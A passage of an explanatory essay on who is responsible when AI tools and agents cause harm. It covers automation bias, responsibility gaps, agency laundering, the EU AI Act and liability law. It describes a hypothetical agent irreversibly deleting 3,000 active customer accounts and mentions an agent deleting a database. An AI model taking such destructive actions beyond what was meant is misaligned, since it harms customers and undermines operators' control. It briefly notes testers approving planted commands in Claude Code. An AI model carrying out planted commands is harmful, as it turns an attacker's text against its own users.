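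That seems right, but only because of the detail about gig workers. A tool's average accuracy means little for an applicant from a group that it handles badly. Without such a detail, a bad outcome isn't enough to show excessive trust, though they treat it as enough in the pathologists' case. They do accept that deference can be rational when a tool reliably and significantly outperforms people on tasks that people can't verify in a reasonable time.

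Their standard is higher for decisions about life, death or other basic interests, which an operator must be able to justify by the facts of the particular case. A system's general reliability is a reason to trust it, but isn't enough by itself to justify what happens to this person. They suggest that a fatal error by a deferring human is more troubling than the same error by a fully autonomous system, because the human was there to exercise judgement. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) goes further, arguing that a machine's decision can be an injustice even when human experts agree with it, because respect for human dignity sometimes requires a moral agent to own the decision.

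These arguments are persuasive for a prison sentence or a military strike, where part of the decision is whether the reasons justify doing something terrible to a person. They are weaker for a diagnosis. With the numbers above, a doctor who always used independent judgement would give four times as many wrong answers as one who always deferred to the tool. A patient might reasonably prefer the doctor who defers because the tool is right in 19 out of 23 disagreements.

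Jovchevski and colleagues also think that strong bias damages the operator's autonomy. In one of their arguments, a radiologist sees that a lung nodule has spiky edges and that the patient has smoked heavily, which both suggest that the nodule needs further investigation. But the radiologist discharges the patient because the software classified the nodule as benign. The action conflicts with the radiologist's own belief, so it isn't fully self-governed.

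Another argument is that working conditions can partly excuse staff for not challenging a tool. Staff who must write long justifications whenever they disagree with it, and who get little practice at deciding without it, may stop seeing themselves as having the authority to disagree. If their employer has worn down their confidence in this way, it is badly placed to complain when they don't speak up.

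Some operators defer to a tool they don't trust. The same article cites a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers didn't regard risk-assessment tools as particularly reliable but still preferred to use them, because this reduced the risk to themselves. Doctors who depart from the recommendations of NarxCare, which scores patients' risk of misusing drugs such as opioids, may be flagged as "overprescribers" and could lose their licences. These people have judged the tool correctly and defer to protect their careers, not because they are biased. Protecting a career is a fairly poor excuse for sending someone to prison, but whoever created the penalties shares the blame.

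### The argument from predictable use

The provider is rarely present when a tool goes wrong, so any blame it deserves must come from what it did beforehand. The argument for blaming it can run like this:

1. The tool's design makes a harmful kind of use more likely than an available alternative would.
2. The provider knew this or could reasonably have found out.
3. The provider could have chosen the alternative at a reasonable cost, including any loss of usefulness to other people.
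4. Anyone who makes harm to others more likely, when they could have foreseen and reasonably avoided it, shares responsibility for the harm that results, even if another person's action completes it.
5. Therefore, the provider shares responsibility for the harm that results from this kind of use.

The first three premises are factual, so evidence can support or refute them in a particular case. The trials of default prescription sizes support the general idea behind the first premise, since a new default changed about eight prescriptions in 100. *Automation bias in the AI Act* likewise treats a tool's design and the context of its use as causes of automation bias.

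As with those prescriptions, nobody can tell which individual harms a default caused. If a bad default raised the number of harmful choices from 46 to 54 in 100, each victim could show only about a 15% chance that the default caused their harm. This is a problem for a victim who wants compensation, but it doesn't make the provider's decision any better.

The second premise is easier to establish against a company that can check the records on its own servers than against a small firm that sells a program and never hears from the buyer.

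The third premise exempts makers of kitchen knives from responsibility for stabbings. They can foresee that a few buyers will stab someone, but no one knows how to make a knife that cuts food and can't cut people. A chatbot's provider, by contrast, can train the model to refuse certain requests. The model will then also refuse some innocent ones, and the provider has to take that drawback into account. Under this argument, a provider is therefore responsible only for predictable misuse that it could have reduced without giving up too much.

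The moral argument depends mostly on premise 4, which people generally accept in ordinary life. For example, a builder who leaves a trench unlit shares the blame when a pedestrian looking at a phone falls in. The pedestrian should have looked, but the builder knew that some pedestrians wouldn't, and a lamp was cheap.

### Neutral tools and free choices

One objection is that tools are morally neutral, so only their users can be at fault. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes this as philosophers' traditional view of tools. A prescribing program lacks the control and knowledge that moral blame requires, so there is no point in blaming it. But the argument from predictable use blames the people who designed the program. To answer that argument, the objector would have to claim that design doesn't affect how people use a tool, and the evidence on defaults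 contradicts this.

A more practical version of the objection uses a rule of thumb. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes how people usually treat old cars, refrigerators and guns: they hold the operator responsible, and sometimes blame the manufacturer if the machine didn't meet its specification. This rule works well for a car whose brakes fail, but badly for a tool that is right 95% of the time, because the tool meets its specification even when it gives a wrong answer. The operator would be responsible for all five errors in 100 cases, including any the operator had no way to spot.

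The specification itself can also be at fault. Köbis and colleagues gave their participants a machine with a "maximize profit" dial. The machine presumably worked as its designers intended, but that would hardly be a defence for anyone who sold such a dial to businesses.

Another objection is that, although design matters, the operator's free choice breaks the link between the design and the harm. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the classic account in *Causation in the Law* (1959). Roughly, a later act breaks the link if it is free, deliberate and informed. A fraudster who uses a chatbot to write false invoices meets all these conditions, but a doctor who accepts an AI tool's wrong reading of a scan doesn't know it is wrong and isn't choosing to misdiagnose anyone. So this objection gives providers a much stronger defense against blame for deliberate misuse than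 for over-reliance.

Providers can sometimes be blamed even when someone misuses their tools deliberately. Suppose a shopkeeper sells petrol to a customer who has just threatened to burn down a neighbour's house. The customer freely chooses to light the match, but the shopkeeper still did something wrong by selling the petrol. An ordinary petrol station does nothing wrong when it serves thousands of motorists it knows nothing about. A provider that can see from its own records that many people are using its image generator to make fake nude images of strangers is closer to the shopkeeper.

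*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* suggests that a person who delegates to an AI agent is like someone who appoints a representative. On that analogy, the user remains responsible for the agent's foreseeable actions and can never pass the responsibility entirely to the model's provider or the toolmaker. This is a good reason to hold users responsible, but it doesn't excuse providers, because two parties can both be responsible for the same foreseeable action.

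### Why the shares need not add up to 100%

Both objections are more tempting if responsibility is a fixed amount, so that assigning more to the operator leaves less for the provider. People often seem to think this way, including the participants in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* who saw the user as less of a cause when the story included a developer.

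Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and blame*, propose a measure of causal responsibility that has no fixed total:

degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (1 + *k*)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have had to change before this party's action made the difference. Suppose a committee of 11 approves a plan by six votes to five. Any of the six could have defeated it by switching sides, so *k* is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the vote is 11 to nothing, five other members would have had to switch before any one vote mattered, so *k* is 5 and each member's degree is 1/6.

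Suppose a program fills in a dangerous dose and a doctor approves it without reading it. If a safer default would have prevented the harm, and so would a proper check, then the provider and the doctor each have a degree of responsibility of 1. Holding the doctor fully responsible does not reduce the provider's responsibility. Suppose instead that the program had two faulty settings, made by separate companies, and either was enough to cause the overdose. Each company's degree would then be 1/2, because correcting one setting would not have prevented the overdose unless the other was also corrected.

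A party can have a high degree of responsibility without deserving blame, since it may have had no idea what would happen. Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a party should expect to have, given its beliefs. For example, if a provider believed there was a 20% chance that its setting would be decisive for some harm, and no chance that it would play a lesser role, its degree of blame would be 0.2. If the calculation used only the provider's actual beliefs, the provider could lower its blame by not investigating, so it makes more sense to use what it ought to have believed.

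Compensation, unlike blame, has to be divided. If a victim loses $1 million, the payments can't usefully add up to $2 million. But a company that pays 30% of the damages may be more than 30% to blame, because its share may reflect practical matters such as which party can afford insurance.

### The responsibility gap and its critics

These arguments assume that at least one party did something wrong. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes nobody would be responsible for what a learning machine does. As *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the argument, neither the manufacturer nor the operator can fully predict the machine's behaviour. If people are responsible only for what they could control and foresee, then perhaps nobody is responsible for that behaviour.

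Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. Such a weapon might attack soldiers who are surrendering. It would seem unfair to blame the programmers if they couldn't have predicted the attack, or the commanding officer if the weapon chose its own target. Punishing the weapon would be pointless. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

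*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, denies that autonomous AI causes a responsibility gap. A common argument against such a gap is that people can be negligent or reckless even when they can't predict a particular mistake. The provider of the 95% accurate tool doesn't know which patients will get wrong answers, but it knows that about five in 100 will. Likewise, an officer who launches a weapon knowing that nobody can predict its targets has recklessly risked other people's lives, and the officer controlled the decision to launch.

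This reply covers most of the harms that have caused controversy. The harm at Minab, for instance, started with an outdated database entry that people had several chances to correct, and it can be explained without a theory of unpredictable learning machines.

The reply doesn't cover harm that nobody had reason to expect even after taking proper care, but such harm also happens without AI. If a healthy driver has a first seizure at the wheel and hits a cyclist, people can accept that nobody is to blame, and an insurer can still pay the cyclist. A similar accident with a machine would be sad, but not obviously a new moral problem.

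Blame may not be the only thing that goes missing. As *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* notes, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci divided the responsibility gap into four. In rough terms:

- **Culpability:** nobody deserves blame for the harm.
- **Moral accountability:** nobody can explain the decision to the people it affected.
- **Public accountability:** no official can answer for it to the public.
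- **Active responsibility:** nobody regards preventing the harm as their job.

Showing that somebody was negligent closes only the gap in culpability, not other gaps in responsibility. If a bank recklessly buys a lending system that none of its staff understand, the bank is culpable, but a rejected applicant still can't get an explanation.

John Danaher has argued that responsibility gaps are sometimes welcome because they relieve people of tragic choices. A doctor with two dying patients and one ventilator might well be grateful for a system that chooses between them. Sparing the doctor is humane, but someone at the hospital still decided how the system would choose. If the hospital also disclaims the decision, the patients' families have nobody to argue with. *Bearing the Moral Weight* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, as its central claim is that somebody ought to carry the burden.

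*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) argues that developers, platform operators and the people who maintain an AI agent's add-on skills all contribute to what the agent does, in proportions that nobody planned. On this account, no party meets the threshold for culpability, so victims have nobody to hold to account.

This argument again depends on treating responsibility as a fixed amount. If ten parties share one unit of blame equally, each gets a tenth, which may look too small to matter. But if any of the ten could have prevented the harm alone, each has a degree of responsibility of 1, and adding more parties doesn't reduce it. The argument is stronger when every contribution was harmless by itself and every party took reasonable care.

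When no one is accountable for a harm, someone may still be responsible for that lack of accountability. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) calls this *second-order responsibility*. Suppose nobody reviews a paper submitted to a scientific conference. If the chair never assigned it to a reviewer, no reviewer has failed, but the chair is responsible for the fact that nobody was accountable for the review. By the same reasoning, a company that deploys an agent without assigning anyone to monitor it can't defend itself by saying that no employee was responsible.

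### Crumple zones and laundering

When responsibility is hard to trace, people often blame whoever was closest to the failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this the *moral crumple zone* in 2019. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside, but Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can end up protecting the technology and its makers by taking the blame for a failure. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the crew, startled by the sudden emergency, made serious errors and stalled the plane.

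The idea of a crumple zone is easy to stretch too far, because almost anyone who uses a computer could claim to be one. A fair test is whether a competent person in the same job, with the same time, information and authority, could have prevented the harm. The loan officers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed could not have done so, because they couldn't change the software's decisions. The Detroit detectives could have looked for independent evidence before arresting Robert Williams, so it was fair to blame them.

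The testers who approved planted commands in Claude Code fall somewhere in between. They could read each command and reject it. But when about 86% of reviewers approve a dangerous command, part of the blame belongs to whoever designed the review process.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns organisations not to place human experts in a chain of delegation merely to absorb liability when they lack meaningful control over the outcome. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) argue that a bored or distracted person overseeing a drone may miss a danger, so there can be strong reasons to block the most dangerous control options. Blocking them makes crashes less likely, but it also reduces the overseer's moral responsibility, because their actions have less effect on whether the drone crashes. A provider that removes an operator's choices for safety may be right to do so, but it should expect to take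 on the responsibility that went with them.

People can also shift blame towards the machine. The philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham call this *agency laundering*. Roughly, someone with power over a decision hands the decision to a technology or process, credits it with qualities such as neutrality or accuracy, and so obscures their own responsibility. For example, a school district might dismiss teachers on the basis of a score and describe the dismissals as the objective result of the data, even though the district chose the score, the threshold and the consequence.

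Delegating a decision to a tool does not by itself launder responsibility for it. If the district published the threshold, heard appeals and announced that it had chosen the formula, it would rely on the tool just as heavily but hide nothing.

Describing AI agents as autonomous makes it easier for people to avoid responsibility for harm. In Undark (2026), a bioethicist argues that giving AI systems legal personhood would risk formalising "responsibility laundering", in which people escape blame by blaming the agent. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore sums up the excuse as "The model recommended, the agent acted, the human shrugged" in a similar warning quoted by SmarterArticles.

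Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, trace the confusion to two meanings of "autonomous". Engineers call a system autonomous if it can carry out operations without a prompt at each step. Philosophers in the tradition of Kant call a being autonomous if it can give itself moral laws and act on them, which no current AI system can do. A company that explains a deleted database by citing the agent's "autonomous behaviour" is describing autonomy in the first sense but excusing itself as if the agent were autonomous in the second. People chose the agent's permissions, trained the model and authorised its use.

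Providers can also push responsibility onto users. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) found that the terms of service it examined treat an agent's behaviour as an extension of the user's intent. Under these terms, users own the output and are responsible for it, regardless of how much the agent did by itself. A provider could therefore advertise an agent as able to work alone, then treat whatever it does as something the customer meant to do. But the more a provider encourages customers to leave an agent unattended, the less plausible it is that they intended each of its actions.

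### When the machine carries out the act

An AI agent may take dozens of steps without anyone approving each one. One model might draft a plan, another retrieve the data and a separate tool carry out a transaction. A 2026 framework in the journal *Digital Society* calls the result a *responsibility cascade*. According to SmarterArticles' summary, moral responsibility diminishes from one step of the workflow to the next.

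Imagine that the manager of an online shop tells an agent to delete the accounts of customers who haven't ordered anything for two years. The agent searches the website's orders but not the telephone orders. It then passes a list to a deletion tool, which permanently removes 3,000 active customers along with their store credit. Each party did something that looks minor:

| Party | What it did | What would have prevented the harm |
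|---|---|---|
| Shop manager | Gave a loose instruction and permission to delete | Asking to see the list first |
| Agent's provider | Allowed mass deletion without confirmation | Requiring confirmation |
| Deletion tool's provider | Made deletions permanent at once | Keeping deleted records for 30 days |

Any one of these precautions would have saved the accounts, so each of the three parties has a degree of responsibility of 1. Their responsibility is undiminished but harder to see, because each can blame the others and none of them watched the whole process.

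Dividing the work among companies affects what each party could have known. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) points out that each company in an AI supply chain typically sees only its own part, and that harm can come from interactions that nobody can easily observe. Suppose a job has 20 steps, made by different companies, and each step works 99% of the time. If failures are independent, the whole job fails about 18% of the time, even though every supplier can truthfully advertise 99% reliability.

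The party that put the 20 steps together is the one best placed to do this sum. For that reason, it is hard to accept its plea that every component was reliable. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes a similar line, treating the agent that coordinates the other tools as the focal point of responsibility for the service, as a proxy for the intent of its author or designer. Under this approach, an agent's designer should have it reject false results from the tools it calls. (Moral responsibility doesn't guarantee a legal remedy, and Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that serious gaps in liability remain, especially for the developers of models.)

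*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) denies that agents change the structure of responsibility. It argues that what people call an agent's autonomy is human agency delegated to a computer and carried out unsupervised. The growing delay between an action and any human check raises the stakes, it argues, but people remain responsible. The paper is right about who can be responsible, but it overlooks a change in when people have to act responsibly, since most of the operator's control now comes before the agent starts.

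The distinction between weak and strong automation bias becomes harder to apply for the same reason. The shop manager didn't ignore telephone orders they had seen, so there was no strong bias. Failing to check the list looks like weak bias, but the manager used an agent to avoid that sort of checking. A better test of negligence is whether the manager took reasonable care in choosing the task, granting permission to delete and arranging a backup. An agent that can permanently delete customer accounts needs much more supervision than one that drafts birthday messages, and the manager could have known that before the agent started.

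Mühlhoff (2026) sets a stricter limit in *What does “delegation” mean in LLM use*. Users should keep their independent judgement, their control over the underlying knowledge and their ability to justify the decision. Without these, delegation risks becoming "moral abdication". This is a sensible demand for someone using a language model to grade students or advise patients, but it would rule out most useful delegation if applied to every step of an agent's work. People already delegate to accountants and mechanics whose work they couldn't check, and this seems acceptable as long as they choose carefully and somebody competent is responsible for the work.

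Requiring more human approvals may not help. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that overseers who receive too many requests may start approving them by rule of thumb. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) describes the same problem in software companies where agents write code faster than people can understand it. Suppose agents submit 400 changes a day and the company requires a reviewer to approve all of them, but the reviewer can properly read only 40. At least 360 of the approvals each day are then for changes that nobody has understood. More automated checks can make this worse by giving the reviewer another reason not to look closely.

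The paper proposes redesigning who decides what, or making someone responsible for whole batches of work or for the system itself instead of for each change. That would be more honest than collecting 360 signatures that don't reflect real review. But the person responsible for the system would need the authority to slow the agents down. Otherwise, the company would just be shifting blame to someone more senior who still couldn't prevent the harm.

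*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* proposes tying responsibility to recorded stages of the work, so that it is clear who started an action, who approved the plan, who carried out the change and who put it into use. Such a record would show that the shop manager started the deletion and that nobody approved the list, but not whether somebody should have approved it. That depends partly on what the provider led its customers to expect. If it told them they no longer needed to confirm each step, it can't fairly call them negligent for not confirming. But if it recommended in its instructions a human check before any permanent deletion, and the manager skipped it to save ten minutes, the manager has much less of an excuse.

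## Statutes and liability rules

When a shop manager skips a recommended check and a customer loses store credit as a result, who has to pay depends on the law, and laws differ in what they assume about operators. The EU's AI Act relies on operators to read and follow a tool's instructions. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a provider may have to pay in full even when a careless operator helped cause the injury. American courts mostly ask what the provider could have foreseen, and often let a jury divide the fault.

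The AI Act sets safety rules, which regulators enforce with fines. It doesn't provide compensation, so injured people have to claim it under the directive or their own country's negligence law.

### What the AI Act asks of operators

The AI Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system in its work a *deployer*, which is roughly what "operator" means here. *Article 3*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines a system's *intended purpose* as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". Courts and regulators can find that purpose in the instructions, the technical documentation and the provider's sales materials. A company that advertises an agent as safe to leave running overnight would therefore struggle to argue that it had intended only supervised use.

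*Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use outside the intended purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems. This may include over-reliance, because the intended purpose includes the conditions of use. If the instructions for a scan-reading tool tell doctors to check each answer, a doctor who never checks is arguably misusing the tool, even though they are still using it to read scans, and any provider could have predicted this.

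The strictest duties concern *high-risk* systems, which include many tools for hiring, credit scoring and policing, and some AI components of products such as medical devices. (The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so it doesn't cover cases like Minab or Lavender.) Providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of intended use and foreseeable misuse. They must reduce those risks through design as far as technically feasible, and address the rest through safeguards, information and training.

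Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits, overriding their output and stopping them. Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, which the article calls automation bias. That is a modest requirement, given that pilots and medical students in the experiments had clear reminders to check and still followed the machine. *Automation bias in the AI Act* questions whether lawmakers should have regulated the bias instead of just requiring awareness of it.

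The article sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before an operator acts on it. This might have helped Robert Williams in Detroit, but only if the two reviewers had looked for independent evidence. EU or national law can exempt the police where lawmakers consider the rule disproportionate.

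Under Article 26, operators must take measures to ensure they use a high-risk system according to its instructions. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, and suspend it if they have reason to think it is dangerous. An employer that allowed its staff 20 seconds per decision would have trouble showing it had given them enough support.

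The provider writes the instructions, so it strongly influences what the operator must do. It could write "check every output against the original documents", which would put operators in breach whenever they skipped a check to save time. Article 14 limits this somewhat. If nobody could realistically check every output, people can't oversee the system effectively, and the provider is arguably in breach as well.

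An operator can also become the provider under Article 25. Suppose a company uses a general-purpose chatbot, which isn't high-risk, to rank job applicants. The company has changed the chatbot's purpose to a high-risk one, so it takes on the provider's duties, including risk management and technical documentation. The original provider must still cooperate and hand over information, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

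This rule shifts responsibility to operators who depart significantly from the design, but it covers a change of purpose only if the system wasn't already high-risk. An operator who moves a high-risk system to a different high-risk job becomes its provider only after a *substantial modification*, which the Act defines as a change to the system. Lawyers could dispute whether a new use of unaltered software counts.

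### Which duties apply now

Most of these duties don't bind anyone yet. The European Union postponed them in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte points out in *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) that the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 did not change.

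| Duties | Start date |
|---|---|
| Original list of banned practices; AI literacy | 2 February 2025 |
| Providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| General start date, including most transparency duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market by August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and policing | 2 December 2027 |
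| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The articles on oversight, instructions and changes of purpose all fall under the last two rows. A hospital that ignores the instructions for an AI scan-reader today isn't breaching Article 26, although it may be breaching its ordinary duty of care to patients.

If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have a later deadline instead. This gives providers a reason to keep an old design, even where a better interface would reduce over-reliance.

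The amendments also weakened the training duty, one of the few that already apply to ordinary operators. Organisations previously had to ensure, as best they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they must take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. An operator could probably comply by offering a course even if its staff learned very little from it.

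The same regulation contains the EU's most detailed treatment of foreseeable misuse, in a new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if it intends its system to make such images, or if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. Those safeguards must take account of workarounds that users could find without "significant technical modification". Operators break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making such images, so someone who uses an unsafe image generator to make birthday cards does not break it.

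This fits the earlier distinction between casual and determined misuse. A provider must plan for people who type a one-sentence prompt or look up a simple trick. It is much less responsible when someone retrains an open-weight model to remove its restrictions, though it may still need to respond to reports of misuse.

### The Product Liability Directive

EU countries must bring their laws into line with the new Product Liability Directive by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the directive originally covered products that companies put on the market after 9 December, but a correction changed the date to 8 December. Products already on the market by then stay under the old rules.

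Many countries were behind in late summer, when Reed Smith counted the national laws:

| Progress | Countries |
|---|---|
| Finished | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | 12, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along |
| First steps only | 7, including France and Ireland |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Some have probably finished since then. If a country misses the deadline, a victim there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, but national courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can.

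The directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products, meaning they must pay "regardless of fault" (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*). It expressly covers software, including AI. But it compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of data they don't use for work. It doesn't cover a refused loan, a wrongful arrest or a shop's lost customer accounts.

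A product is *defective* if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, or that the law requires. Courts consider how the provider presented the product, its instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning after sale. The directive's preamble says that foreseeable use includes misuse that isn't unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a lapse in concentration by someone using a machine. It also says that warnings can't by themselves make an otherwise defective product safe. A provider therefore can't expect to escape liability just by telling users to always check a tool's output if they predictably don't check it.

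One wrong answer doesn't necessarily make a tool defective. If the provider openly says its software is right 95% of the time, the public can hardly expect it never to fail. But people may be entitled to expect it to perform as well as advertised and not to miss things any trained person would see. Lawyers will probably spend a lot of time on this, because the directive has no accuracy threshold.

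The rules on shared fault matter most for operators. If the injured person was also at fault, a court can reduce or remove the manufacturer's liability. If someone else was also at fault, the manufacturer still owes the victim the full amount. For example, if a doctor carelessly accepts a defective tool's wrong reading and harms a patient who did nothing wrong, the manufacturer must pay the patient in full. It can then try to recover some of the money from the doctor's hospital under national law. If the operator is also the victim, as when a driver carelessly trusts a defective car and crashes, a court can reduce the operator's compensation.

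Victims still have to prove defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume that the product was defective if any of these is true:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use.

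The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that what they cannot prove is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding language for "excessive difficulties", which might help victims there more than the directive allows.

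The delay to the AI Act also affects these cases. Scan-reading software that doctors can't oversee effectively would breach Article 14, and that breach could have triggered the presumption of a defect. Until 2028 at the earliest, people harmed by such software will have to rely on other safety rules or another presumption.

Disclosure also helps only if someone kept a record. Piernot warns in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation legally required to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Businesses commonly log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the thresholds or the retrieved documents. The provider may since have replaced the model, leaving nobody able to say which settings produced the result.

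Countries also differ on liability for unforeseeable harm. The directive usually lets manufacturers escape liability if they prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Germany keeps this defence for most products, but Finland excludes it. A Finnish victim could therefore get compensation for an unforeseeable defect in an AI tool, even if philosophers would say that no one was to blame.

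### American product liability

American product liability is mostly state law, so the rules vary by state. Courts have not settled when software counts as a "product". If it doesn't, a victim usually has to prove that the provider was negligent. The AI LEAD Act, a bill published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, would settle this by defining an AI system as a "covered product". The law firm Leake & Andersson writes in *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* that it is unclear whether the Trump administration would support the bill's approach.

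Where product law does apply, a product has a *design defect* under a common test if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the foreseeable risk and the product isn't reasonably safe without it. Courts compare the costs and benefits of the change. Suppose a confirmation step would prevent eight injuries a year, each costing $100,000, or $800,000 in total. Omitting the step looks like a defect if it would cost $300,000 a year in engineering and lost time, but the provider has a good defense if it would cost $5 million. Courts in some states instead ask whether the product is as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, and California uses both tests.

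The cost-benefit test closely resembles the moral argument about predictable use. The trials of default settings could be useful evidence in applying the test, since they show how much an alternative design changes what people do.

A provider can also be liable for *failure to warn* if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A warning doesn't generally excuse a dangerous design when a safer one was practical. For drugs and many medical devices, most states let the manufacturer warn the doctor instead of the patient. The theory is that the doctor will weigh the risk and pass on what matters, but this is optimistic because doctors often dismiss drug alerts.

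The *misuse defence* protects a provider from liability for uses that it couldn't reasonably have foreseen. Foreseeable misuse usually isn't a complete defence, though a jury may take it into account when dividing fault. A provider that can see its customers' behaviour on its own servers will find it harder to argue that the behaviour was unforeseeable.

Under *comparative fault*, a victim's own carelessness reduces the damages:

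payment = damages × (1 − victim's share of the fault)

A driver who suffers $1 million in losses and is 10% at fault would recover $900,000. With the same losses, a driver who is 55% at fault would recover $450,000 in California, which has no cut-off, but nothing in the many states that bar claims from people who are mostly at fault. A few states still bar negligence claims by anyone who was even slightly negligent.

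When the victim is someone other than the operator, the jury divides the fault between the operator and the provider. In some states, each then pays only its own share. Other states let the victim collect the whole amount from either of them, at least in some cases. California lets the victim collect all economic losses, such as medical bills, from either one, but each pays only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering.

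### One injury in three versions

Suppose a hospital buys software that ranks brain scans by urgency so that radiologists read the most urgent ones first. It gives a low rank to the scan of a patient with a bleed in the brain. The delay leaves the patient with brain damage and $1 million in losses. Assume that the software went on sale after 8 December 2026, that the EU country involved has implemented the directive, and that the American court treats software as a product. (Assume also that federal approval of the software doesn't block the American lawsuit, as it can for some medical devices.)

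Suppose the software gives a low rank to a scan that shows a bleed. The instructions allow radiologists to leave low-ranked scans for up to four hours, and a radiologist reads this one after three and a half. The hospital is probably not liable in the EU or the United States unless it had reason to know that the ranking was unreliable, because following a manufacturer's instructions is good, though not conclusive, evidence of care. In the EU, the provider is likely to be liable if software that misses a bleed like this is less safe than people are entitled to expect. In the United States, the patient would need to show that a safer design was practical or that the provider didn't disclose a weakness. The patient may get no compensation from anyone if the miss was one of the few errors that even good software makes.

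**Warning ignored.** The patient moved during the scan and blurred the image. The software displays a warning that it can't rank blurred scans reliably and that a radiologist should read the scan immediately. A technician dismisses the warning, and the scan waits in the queue. The hospital is now likely liable for negligence in both systems. The provider could be liable too if the design made this mistake predictable. Perhaps the warning appears on every second scan, or the software could have put all blurred images at the top of the list.

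Say that the $1 million consists of $600,000 in medical costs and lost earnings and $400,000 for pain and suffering. An American jury finds the hospital 70% at fault and the provider 30%. The most that the patient could collect from the provider depends on where the case takes place:

| Rule | Most the provider would owe the patient |
|---|---|
| American state where each party pays only its share | $300,000 |
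| California | $720,000 ($600,000 + 30% of $400,000) |
| EU directive, if the software is defective | $1 million |

A hospital normally has insurance, so the patient would probably get the full amount in any of these places. The difference matters more when the operator is a small business that can't pay. The provider then bears the loss in the EU, while the victim bears it in a state where each party pays only its own share.

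A hospital uses an AI tool to order its queue of scans. The tool's instructions say that a radiologist must read every scan, but to save money, the hospital starts sending home patients with low-ranked scans without anyone looking at the images. It is now using the tool to rule out disease, and is likely to be liable in both the United States and the EU. In the United States, this is where the provider has its strongest misuse defence. In the EU, the provider would argue that the product was safe for any reasonably foreseeable use. Both arguments become much weaker if the provider's sales staff suggested that the tool could replace radiologists, or if its records showed that dozens of hospitals were already using it this way.

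It is less clear whether the hospital would also become a provider under the AI Act. Software like this will probably already be high-risk once the high-risk rules apply, and the hospital changed the software's use without changing the software itself. Either way, the hospital would breach Article 26.

### California's AB 316

In the hospital cases, a person could always have looked at the scan. When an agent deletes accounts or sends money without anyone approving each step, both the operator and the provider may be tempted to say that the agent did it by itself. California's AB 316 has banned that defense since January 2026. Under the text in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, no one who "developed, modified, or used" the AI may defend themselves by asserting that it "autonomously caused the harm".

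The law therefore applies to both the shop manager whose agent deleted 3,000 customer records and the agent's provider, but it doesn't make either liable. Under California's general rule, which the Legislature restated in its analysis of the bill, people are responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care, except to the extent that the victims brought the injury on themselves. A customer suing the shop for negligence still has to prove that the shop failed to take ordinary care.

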